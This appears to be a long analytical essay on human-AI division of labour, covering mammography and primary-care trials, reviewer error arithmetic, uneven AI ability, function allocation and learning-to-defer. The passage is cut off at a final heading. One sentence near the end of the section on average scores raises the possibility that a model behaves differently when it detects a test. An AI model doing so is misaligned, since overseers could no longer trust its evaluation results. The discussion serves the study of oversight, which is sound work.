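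Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did, but it did not show that AI was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

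Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Screening found 6.4 of about 8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 of about 6.8 without it. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, so it partly restates the higher detection rate. Any harmless cancers among those extra ones would also raise sensitivity. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those confined to the milk ducts. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

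The MASAI trial is good evidence that a programme can replace many second readings with AI without missing more cancers. It can't show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by AI.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the trial's limit for being no worse than the standard. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only a hint that the radiologist added something to the AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus AI as an independent third reader did better than the standard method.

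The Korean AI-STREAM study is the closest modern equivalent of early computer-aided detection (CAD) in the United States, because a single radiologist read each mammogram with the software's advice. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The largest studies of early CAD used the same arrangement and found no improvement in accuracy, so better software probably explains much of the difference.

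### How much did the radiologists add?

The German PRAIM study is less rigorous than MASAI but more informative about what each side contributed. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose, one examination at a time, whether to use software that did two things:

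- It tagged examinations it considered clearly normal, which came to 57% of the total.
- If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the software considered it highly suspicious, it showed an alert, marked the area and asked the radiologist to look again.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists tended to use the AI for easier examinations, and the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. More than half of the adjusted gain was in cancers confined to the milk ducts, and the increase in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

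The alerts worked much better than early CAD's marks. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted about half, and found 204 cancers as a result, or one for every 11 alerts. Early CAD made thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found, even on an optimistic estimate, so radiologists had much less reason to take its marks seriously.

The radiologists' checks on the AI were less productive. In the AI group, they read 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 7,700 examinations and 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than without AI. When radiologists read everything, detection was 17.6% higher.

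This is a calculation, not a trial, and it can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Still, it suggests that human review of the clearest cases adds a little safety but causes many unnecessary recalls. Whether finding 20 more cancers justifies almost 1,900 false alarms is a value judgment that can't be made from accuracy figures alone.

### AI in ordinary clinics

Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, illustrate that better decisions on paper do not always make patients healthier. Clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship, provide most of the care there. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs a language model in the background of the electronic record, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green light means the tool found no problem, a yellow light offers optional advice, and a red light opens a warning that the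 clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients of clinicians with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

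The authors worked mainly for Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the model. The reviewers judged care from written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may reflect better record-keeping.

A randomised trial followed in 2025. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first to test whether generative AI improves results for patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

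In the trial, treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, although a modest one is still possible. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI.

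The effect may have been weak partly because failures were rare. There were only 196 in total, so even a useful tool's benefit would have been hard to detect. Another possible reason is that clinicians often did not act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 28% of cases. On these figures, the clinicians' judgment about when to trust the AI was a bigger problem than the quality of its advice.

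### When the AI sees the patient first

Most of these studies kept the clinician in charge and added AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) instead tested having AI interview the patient without a physician. A version of AMIE, a conversational system from Google, conducted the interview by text but could not give individual medical advice. A primary care physician then reviewed the case and decided what to tell the patient.

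In simulated consultations, the researchers compared the AI with two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction. One group was primary care physicians, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The AI outperformed both groups, and the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations.

The comparison probably favoured the AI, because clinicians don't normally interview patients by text and then withhold their advice. The study shows that a physician can supervise this kind of system after the interview, but not how much the supervision improved the final advice. Measuring that would require a comparison with the AI's recommendations without a physician's approval.

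### Why the results differ

The AI's role explains part of the difference. The table shows what the AI did in the main studies and whether researchers also tested it alone.

| Study | What the AI did | Main measure | AI alone tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gave probabilities to a radiologist | Agreement with experts | Yes |
| Goh and colleagues | Answered a physician's questions | Score on written cases | Yes |
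| Everett and colleagues | Gave an opinion and compared it with the physician's | Score on written cases | Yes |
| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | Sorted mammograms and marked suspicious areas | Interval cancers | No |
| Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Sorted mammograms and questioned some readings | Cancers found at screening | No, but a calculation covers those tagged normal |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Warned clinicians of likely mistakes | Treatment failure | No |

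When AI replaces a second reader or sorts cases, the screening programme benefits even if no radiologist changes their mind about an image. AI that gives advice is useful only if the person acts on good advice and rejects bad advice. This difference helps explain why AI saved so much work in the MASAI trial but gave physicians in the GPT-4 trial almost no benefit.

Advice also works better when the person can check it quickly. If software marks a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor can look at the spot and decide within seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which such marks raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, because the doctor may have to reconsider the whole case. The review concludes that AI has helped with narrow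 detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. Its conclusion about diagnosis rests on the GPT-4 trial alone. The later trial with a structured workflow suggests that the review underestimated what doctors can gain, but not that it underestimated complementarity.

The best role for AI may also depend on the patient. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites work by Dai and Singh, who concluded that AI should screen low-risk patients first and give a second opinion on high-risk patients after a specialist has seen them. They found it better not to use AI at all for some patients in between, which is surprising because doctors are most likely to want help with those cases.

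The AI can also run the task and ask the person for particular contributions. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this with 32 people who planned trips or outlined stories. The AI divided up the work and asked them for preferences, ideas and decisions. Results were better than when the person led and used the AI as a tool, and the trip planners found the work less demanding. The experiment was small and did not test the AI working alone.

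That arrangement suits trip planning because travellers have information about their preferences that the AI lacks. The clinical histories available to the radiologists were useful for the same reason. A person who supplies missing information can improve the result even if their judgment is worse than the machine's, but only until someone gives the machine that information.

In the table, every study that tested AI fully by itself used written cases or old images, while the studies of real patients mostly compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. The evidence against complementarity therefore comes mainly from tests, and the evidence of benefit in practice is mainly for augmentation. ScreenTrustCAD is partly an exception because it compared AI alone with radiologists in an actual screening programme. None of the language-model trials in the table used a model newer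 than GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

### Little comparable evidence for weapons

There seems to be almost no public evidence of this kind for weapons. The reviews that Vaccaro and colleagues used as starting points in 2026 cover medicine, education, software, creative work and productivity, but not military decisions. A proper test would give the same set of possible targets to operators alone, to the machine alone and to operators with the machine, and check all three sets of answers against what the targets actually were. Armed forces could run such a test in simulators, and may have, but they have not published results that outsiders could compare with the medical trials.

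Records from real operations can't fill the gap. Patriot units fired too rarely in Iraq for useful statistics, and nobody knows how the crews or the computer would have done alone. The accuracy Israeli officers reported for Lavender is for the program alone, and no public figure shows how many of its mistakes the officers caught or how many correct results they rejected. After a strike, it may be impossible to establish who the victims were, whereas a screening programme can follow women for two years and count the cancers it missed.

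Driving has far better records of outcomes, but Waymo's crash figures compare its whole system, including remote staff, with people driving alone. The figures therefore don't show how much the staff contribute.

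## Why does rising AI capability make it harder to decide in advance who does a task?

Even if Waymo measured exactly how much its remote staff contribute, the figure would apply only to one version of the software working with one group of people, and the next update could make it wrong. Rising capability makes it harder to assign roles in advance in several ways, though some of the arguments for this are stronger than others.

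### Comparisons go out of date

An assignment of tasks based on comparing people with machines lasts only as long as the comparison holds, as Fitts and colleagues recognised in 1951. As AI improves, these comparisons go out of date faster than they did then.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in text before answering. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI. The median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

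METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a different measure. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of software task, measured by how long an expert would take, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated in January that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If that trend held for the two years a hospital might take to choose and install a system, a length of one hour would grow to about 48 hours.

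AI can also overtake experts quickly on individual tasks. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Within roughly a year, models were ahead. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly done so within only one or two years of being well below their level.

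But fast progress undermines an assignment only if it changes whether people or machines are better at that particular task. Arithmetic, for example, will stay with machines. A new leader on Epoch's index has overtaken another model, which doesn't mean it has overtaken people at a task. Assignments are hard to make in advance for tasks that people and AI do about equally well, and the general trend doesn't show which tasks those are. METR expects the length of task that AI can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

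Whether a person or an AI should do a task can also depend on how much time they get. In one older set of AI research tasks that Margondai and colleagues cite, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Agents have improved a lot since, so the point where people overtake them has probably moved, but even a designer who knew the overall trend perfectly couldn't have used it to work out where that point was.

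### A model with no fixed list of tasks

Designers can only assign the tasks they have listed. Users of a general-purpose model, such as a medical chatbot, keep finding new tasks for it, and an update can enable it to do tasks that nobody has assigned.

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft letters to patients, and a nurse approves each one. A later version also reads the attached test results and sometimes warns that a dose looks wrong. Nobody has decided whether the model or the nurse is responsible for checking doses. After a few useful warnings, the nurse may start to assume that the model is checking doses.

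Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe a similar shift with AI agents. At first a person makes the decisions and the AI helps. Once the agent can take actions, it makes most of the routine decisions and the person handles exceptions. Cheng and Cheng conclude that the conditions for involving a person have to change with the agent's performance, the risk and the context. The kind of review also has to change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of oversight assume software that gives a person a prediction, but someone reviewing an agent from a distance needs a record of its actions.

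This argument is weaker than it seems, because an organisation can restrict what a model can do. An agent clearing out a shared folder can't delete anything without permission, however capable it becomes. Such limits work better for actions than for content, because an agent that can only send email can still make promises, reveal secrets or give medical advice. Restrictions also remove some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive, so the organisation has a reason to loosen them later.

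### Good on average, uneven from case to case

A designer who hands over a whole class of cases to a machine has to infer from the tested cases how it will do on similar ones. This usually works with people, since someone who can add up one restaurant bill can add up another. It works less well with AI models, whose abilities the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged". These models can give inconsistent answers even to identical or similar inputs.

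*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model tried every question six times. The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. A stricter measure was how often a model would get all four versions right four times in a row. On that measure, the top five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

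Part of the drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The pattern of failures is a bigger problem for a designer. A model that failed one version was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Together, the 18 models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed only 11 of 324 attempts at the other three.

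How hard a question seemed to people was also no guide to how well the models would do on it. Across 19 types of question, people tended to do worse on the types that models did better on (correlation −0.64). People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the tasks the models got wrong most often. A policy of giving AI the easy cases and people the hard ones therefore has to specify whether "easy" means easy for people or easy for AI.

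METR found similar unevenness in longer work. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a tool can be very good on average and still be difficult to use well if its users can't tell where it is unreliable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people are bad at predicting where AI is unreliable because its abilities differ from human ones.

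Kelly and colleagues' results probably overstate how often models have trouble with ordinary questions, because they chose questions that had made at least one earlier model fail. Individual human volunteers got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' score on single tries, and the researchers didn't test them on the variants. The gap is also closing. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the strict measure, and its successor scored nine points higher.

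A designer can give a task to people if AI's weakness at it is large and lasting, but a large weakness may not last. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, on which three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. The gap was also large on GAIA, a set of practical questions, when researchers released it in 2023. People scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. According to Margondai and colleagues, AI agents' scores have risen substantially since.

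### When the reviewer is weaker than the machine

Many organisations respond to uneven ability by having a person check everything. Whether that reduces errors depends on three numbers. The machine gets a share *m* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *q* of the machine's correct answers. After review, the error rate is:

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*q*

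Review reduces errors only if *mc* is greater than (1 − *m*)*q*, meaning that the reviewer fixes more answers than they spoil. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.5) and overturns 2% of its correct answers (*q* = 0.02).

| Machine's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors the reviewer misses | Correct answers the reviewer spoils | Errors per 1,000 after review |
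|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 3.8% | 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 19.6 | 29.6 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. They reduce errors by about a third when checking the weaker machine, but increase them by almost half when checking the better one. The reviewer introduces as many errors as they fix when the machine's error rate is *q*/(*c* + *q*), or about 3.8%.

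The more accurate the machine, the more selective the reviewer has to be to avoid adding more errors than they remove. This reviewer is 25 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. Nine times would be enough with a machine that errs in 10% of cases, but the reviewer would have to be 49 times as likely at 2% and 999 times as likely at 0.1%.

In practice, *c* and *q* change as the machine improves. Inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, which is why *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can become more expensive. If *c* fell to 0.3 at an error rate of 2%, review would leave 33.6 errors instead of 29.6. But a reviewer who learned to intervene less might also spoil fewer correct answers. If *q* also fell to 0.005, review would leave 18.9 errors, slightly fewer than the 20 the machine makes alone. A reviewer who catches few errors can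 therefore leave fewer in the final output than one who catches more but spoils more correct answers.

There is some evidence that ordinary reviewers can be weak. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people recruited online and GPT-5 mini, a small model, on knowledge questions, long documents and spotting deception. The people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items, which implies that the reverse was true on about 28%. If these people had overruled the model every time they disagreed with it, they would have corrected about 29% of its errors (*c* = 0.29) and replaced about 40% of its correct answers with wrong ones (*q* = 0.40).

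Real reviewers don't overrule every answer they disagree with, and experts would have done better on many of the questions. But help from the model didn't clearly make people better at catching its errors. On the items where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two likeliest answers with explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The help mostly led people to agree with correct answers more often, which lowers *q* but does little for *c*.

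An organisation can measure *c* by planting errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends doing this periodically, and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing. But planted errors measure *c* only for the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. To measure *q*, someone has to check the overturned answers separately.

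### When some errors are far worse than others

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that 19 of the better machine's 20 errors per 1,000 do one unit of harm each, and the other does 100. The total harm without review is 119 units. If the reviewer still catches half of each kind, and each correct answer they spoil does one unit of harm, the total falls to about 79. Review therefore reduces the harm by about a third, even though it raises the number of errors from 20 to 29.6.

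In this example, review is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches the severe error only slightly more than 10% of the time. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person who is worse than the machine on average.

The benefit of review depends on the reviewer's own mistakes doing little harm. If one in 20 of the answers the reviewer makes worse also becomes a severe error, total harm rises to about 176, well above the level without review. A reviewer who can only pause an action or ask for a second opinion is therefore safer than one who can substitute their own answer, provided that a pause does little harm. Holding fire on a radar track does little harm if it is an airliner, but can lead to the loss of a ship if it is a missile.

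The German breast screening study shows this trade-off. Reviewing the mammograms tagged as normal led to about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found. Someone who thinks finding one cancer justifies that many unnecessary recalls should keep the review, even though it adds many more errors than it removes.

The volume of cases also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI helps people submit three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

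### Evidence about last year's model

Designers could test a division of work between people and AI before fixing anyone's role, but randomised trials take one to two years from design to publication, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). By then the tested model has usually been replaced, so the evidence is about a system that a hospital may no longer be able or willing to use.

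Several groups have measured this delay. In *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), the median tested model was 15.6 months old when the evaluation appeared, and a successor was available in 91.1% of the cases where the researchers could trace one. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,343 medical publications with a median of 14.2 months. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) reports about nine months, but from a hand-picked sample of 40 records.

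*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* also warns against discarding studies just because they are old. A 500-day-old study may still be the best account of what an intervention did, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it doesn't identify the exact system. In Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and this pattern held after the technology changed. Findings about how people behave may stay accurate longer than findings about how often a model is wrong. In the review arithmetic, *m* is the number most likely to go out of date, and it also determines whether a given reviewer helps.

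A hospital can keep its evidence valid by keeping the old model. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing the version and testing again before any upgrade. Later models in that study had higher average scores, but results varied so much within each period that a recent release date did not guarantee better clinical performance. Freezing seems sensible where an upgrade might do harm, but if the new version makes half as many mistakes, waiting exposes patients to errors it would have avoided. The yearly review that NSPM-11 requires for the Pentagon's autonomy policy is a compromise between the same two risks.

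### Each choice changes the next one

If a hospital lets AI do the first reading of every scan, its doctors get less practice at first readings. That lost practice will affect the results when the hospital compares its doctors with the AI a few years later to decide again who should do the task. The AI may win even if doctors with regular practice would have beaten it.

This argument depends on the loss of skill being real and lasting, and the medical evidence for that is mixed. Some older evidence suggests the opposite. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite research from aviation, a closer comparison, in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If that pattern holds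 elsewhere, supervisors will first lose the skills they most need.

Even if reviewers keep their skills, an organisation can also misjudge which decisions are safe to automate. Cheng and Cheng suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions by an agent, the organisation may be able to automate those decisions safely. But a reviewer who has stopped reading leaves the same record as one who has checked everything and found no problems. An organisation that relied on approval rates alone would first remove people from the decisions they were checking least carefully. Once the machine handles every case, nobody collects new evidence of how well people perform without it.

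### Is "who does what" the wrong question?

So far, every argument has assumed that someone can describe a task and then ask who should do it. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject that assumption. The first half of their title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at", a common name for lists like Fitts's. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Function allocation treats people and machines as substitutes. The designer moves a task from one to the other and expects the rest of the work to stay the same.
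2. In practice, automation changes how people work, and they have to adapt their skills and routines to it.
3. The tasks that the designer divided up therefore no longer describe the work once the machine is in place.
4. The more pressing question is "How do we make them get along together?"

Suppose a publisher has a machine draft translations and asks a translator to check them. The translator no longer writes the draft, and the checking changes too. Translators revising their own drafts have already weighed the alternatives for each sentence. When they check a machine's fluent draft, they haven't, so a smooth sentence with the wrong meaning is easier to miss. Comparing human and machine translation would not have shown how well people do this new job.

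Checking an AI agent's work is a new job of the same kind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people looking for mistakes in the record of an agent's steps. With the researchers' redesigned display, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

Some researchers think AI makes the old criticism more urgent. In *Can't we pretty please retire the phrase functional allocation?*, Michael Rayo of Ohio State University complains that AI developers treat a level of automation as a goal and as a reliable description of performance, when in his view it describes only the most the machine can do. He wants designers to plan how people and machines will move between different ways of working together. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a paper on Dekker's website, argues that Fitts's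 approach aimed from the start to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to.

The main reply is that designers still have to decide who does what. Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, accepts that critics of function allocation and other basic concepts have raised real issues. But he thinks their solutions, if widely adopted, could "cripple our discipline", which exists to analyse work and design for it. Other defenders add that theories of cooperation are hard to test because they rarely give a definite answer about whether to automate a particular function. Practitioners also had doubts about the formal methods well before 2002. When Robert Fuld criticised them in print, Hancock and Scallen were more concerned that nobody had answered him than surprised by what he wrote.

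Lintern's side seems right that designers can't avoid deciding who does what. Someone has to set a missile battery either to wait for an order or not to, and wanting people and machines to work well together doesn't settle which. But Dekker and Woods are right that the designer should test the whole arrangement, including the new job it creates for the person. Comparing how well the person and the machine do the old task isn't enough, because the person will be doing a different task afterwards. Testing the whole arrangement takes longer, and each major upgrade may change the person's job again.

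### What a higher average score doesn't settle

Some human roles may remain after a model outscores people, because an average score is weak evidence of reliability over long tasks or in rare conditions. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data in which the tasks agents completed with 80% reliability were about a quarter as long as those they completed with 50% reliability.

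Rare failures also take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 representative cases without a failure. Few organisations can repeat that test for every new version, and for some emergencies there may not be 30,000 realistic cases.

In war and computer security, however well a model does on average, an opponent will look for the inputs that make it fail, like the one version of the spatial question that 15 models got wrong. Because so many models failed on the same version, a second model might not help much as a checker. A less accurate person who makes different mistakes might help more.

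Test results can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. A higher score might then partly reflect a better ability to recognise tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this, so it is a reason to hand a task to the model gradually and keep checking how it behaves in real use.

Finally, people hold some roles by right, and a better machine doesn't remove that right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds some form of human oversight in every legal regime it examines, including European data-protection law, the EU's AI Act and the Indian court judgment on the Aadhaar identity system. But a person with the right to decide can still decide badly. In an experiment described in the same work, giving decision-makers a computer's score didn't make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

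## Can the choice between person and machine be made case by case?

In 1974, researchers at the University of Illinois began a US Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting actions. The project led William Rouse to the insight that either one could often do a task acceptably. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) traces the distinction between static and dynamic allocation to this insight. A static allocation determines who does what, and a dynamic one also determines when.

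Airline pilots already divide control with the automation case by case. They usually control both the aircraft's direction and its height during takeoff, may hand over the height during the climb, and often hand over both during the cruise. They may take back either one to land. If each function had to stay with the pilot or the automation for the whole flight, there would be only four possible designs, and Inagaki points out that none of them is practical.

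Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, modelled the cockpit as a queue in which two very different servers, the pilot and the computer, handle tasks that arrive at random. Their earlier simulations had shown that the pair did better when the computer adapted to the current state of the aircraft, the pilot and itself. They also cite a mathematical study of queues that suggests when adapting is worthwhile. Assigning each arrival according to the current queues cut costs by up to 30% compared with a fixed rule when the system was working close to capacity, but the gain was insignificant at lower loads.

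### When the system makes the switch

In adaptive automation, the system changes who does a task while the work is going on. Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger:

- An event, such as a fighter jet heading for the ground. One system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up, and takes over the controls only if the pilot doesn't respond.
- A measurement of the operator, such as heart rate, pupil size or performance on the task.
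- A model that predicts when the operator will have too much to do.

Events are the easiest trigger for switching control to build in, but an event that overwhelms one operator may hardly trouble another. Measurements of the operator account for this difference, though a drop in performance shows up only after the operator needed help. A model can predict when an operator will need help, but only if it describes that particular operator well.

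*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment in which each participant supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered radio messages, and watched a map on which icons sometimes changed. The researchers used the share of changes a participant noticed as a sign of how well they were keeping track of the situation. In one condition, participants did everything themselves. In a second, software took over identifying the drone's targets at a set point in the mission. In a third, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than 50% of the changes.

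After that point, participants in both automated conditions noticed more changes than those working manually, and they reported a lower workload. Those in the adaptive condition noticed the most, even though the other automated condition gave help to everyone, so more automation was not simply better. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also describe a study of military air traffic controllers with a tool for planning descents. The controllers' workload was lower when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time.

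These were simulations, and the method may be hard to use in the field. Performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a problem, and by then a soldier may no longer need the help. Physiological measures are faster, but in 2007 nobody had shown that they were reliable in rough conditions.

### When the person makes the switch

In adaptable automation, the person decides when to hand over a task. The best-known design is Playbook, which Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman modelled on a sports team's book of plays. The operator calls a play, such as searching a road for bombs, and chooses how much of it to specify. They might let the automation work out the details, or set the route and what each vehicle should do.

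In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments. Participants led up to eight simulated robots in capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer the robots from point to point, or do both. The researchers concluded that the flexible interface improved performance. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) thought the work had only partly validated the idea, and for a relatively simple task. They warned that delegating might add to the operator's workload or take too long.

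Adaptive automation, in which the system reassigns tasks, can surprise the operator. Adaptable automation leaves that decision to the operator, which adds to their work. Rouse noticed this second problem in 1988. People need help most when they are busiest, which is also when they have the least attention to spare for arranging it.

The early experiments that Inagaki reviews reflect this trade-off. In one, people managed a set of tasks more efficiently when they decided when to turn on the automation. In another, they benefited less from having that choice if their workload could change suddenly. Tired participants were also less likely to turn on the automation when they should have. Leaving the choice to the person seems to work best when the work is fairly steady and the person is alert, which is also when they need the least help.

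### Learning to defer

Apart from workload, another reason to vary who does a task is that a person may be better at some cases and a machine at others. One early approach, rejection learning, had the machine decline a case when its confidence was low. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel argued in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that this ignored how well the person receiving the case would decide it. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also learns where that person tends to be right or wrong. In their experiments, they found that this could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased, even if the person was inconsistent or biased.

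In its simplest form, the rule is to hand case *x* to the person if:

*P*(person is right | *x*) > *P*(machine is right | *x*)

Here *x* is all the information the system has about the case, and the machine's probability refers to its best answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) developed a way to train a system to follow this rule. Their method treats "give this to the expert" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses, and the system learns from past cases that include the expert's own answers. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best possible division of cases. The machine can also learn to focus on cases the expert gets wrong.

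Suppose a hospital applies the rule to three X-rays. The probabilities are invented.

| X-ray | Machine's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance of being right | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear fracture | 97% | 94% | The machine |
| An image partly hidden by a metal implant | 62% | 85% | The radiologist |
| A faint shadow | 55% | 50% | The machine |

On average, the machine alone would get 2.14 of these three right, and the radiologist alone would get 2.29. With the rule, the two together would get 2.37. A simpler system that deferred to the radiologist whenever its confidence fell below 80% would also hand over the faint shadow, and would get 2.32 right.

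The faint shadow also shows a weakness in the rule, which gives the case to whoever is more likely to be right, even if neither is likely enough to be right. A doctor in that position would order another test or ask a colleague, so a medical version of the rule needs those options too. It also needs to account for the radiologist's time. If the hospital considers a reading worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points, the image with the implant still qualifies, because the gain is 23 points.

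### CoDoC and what followed

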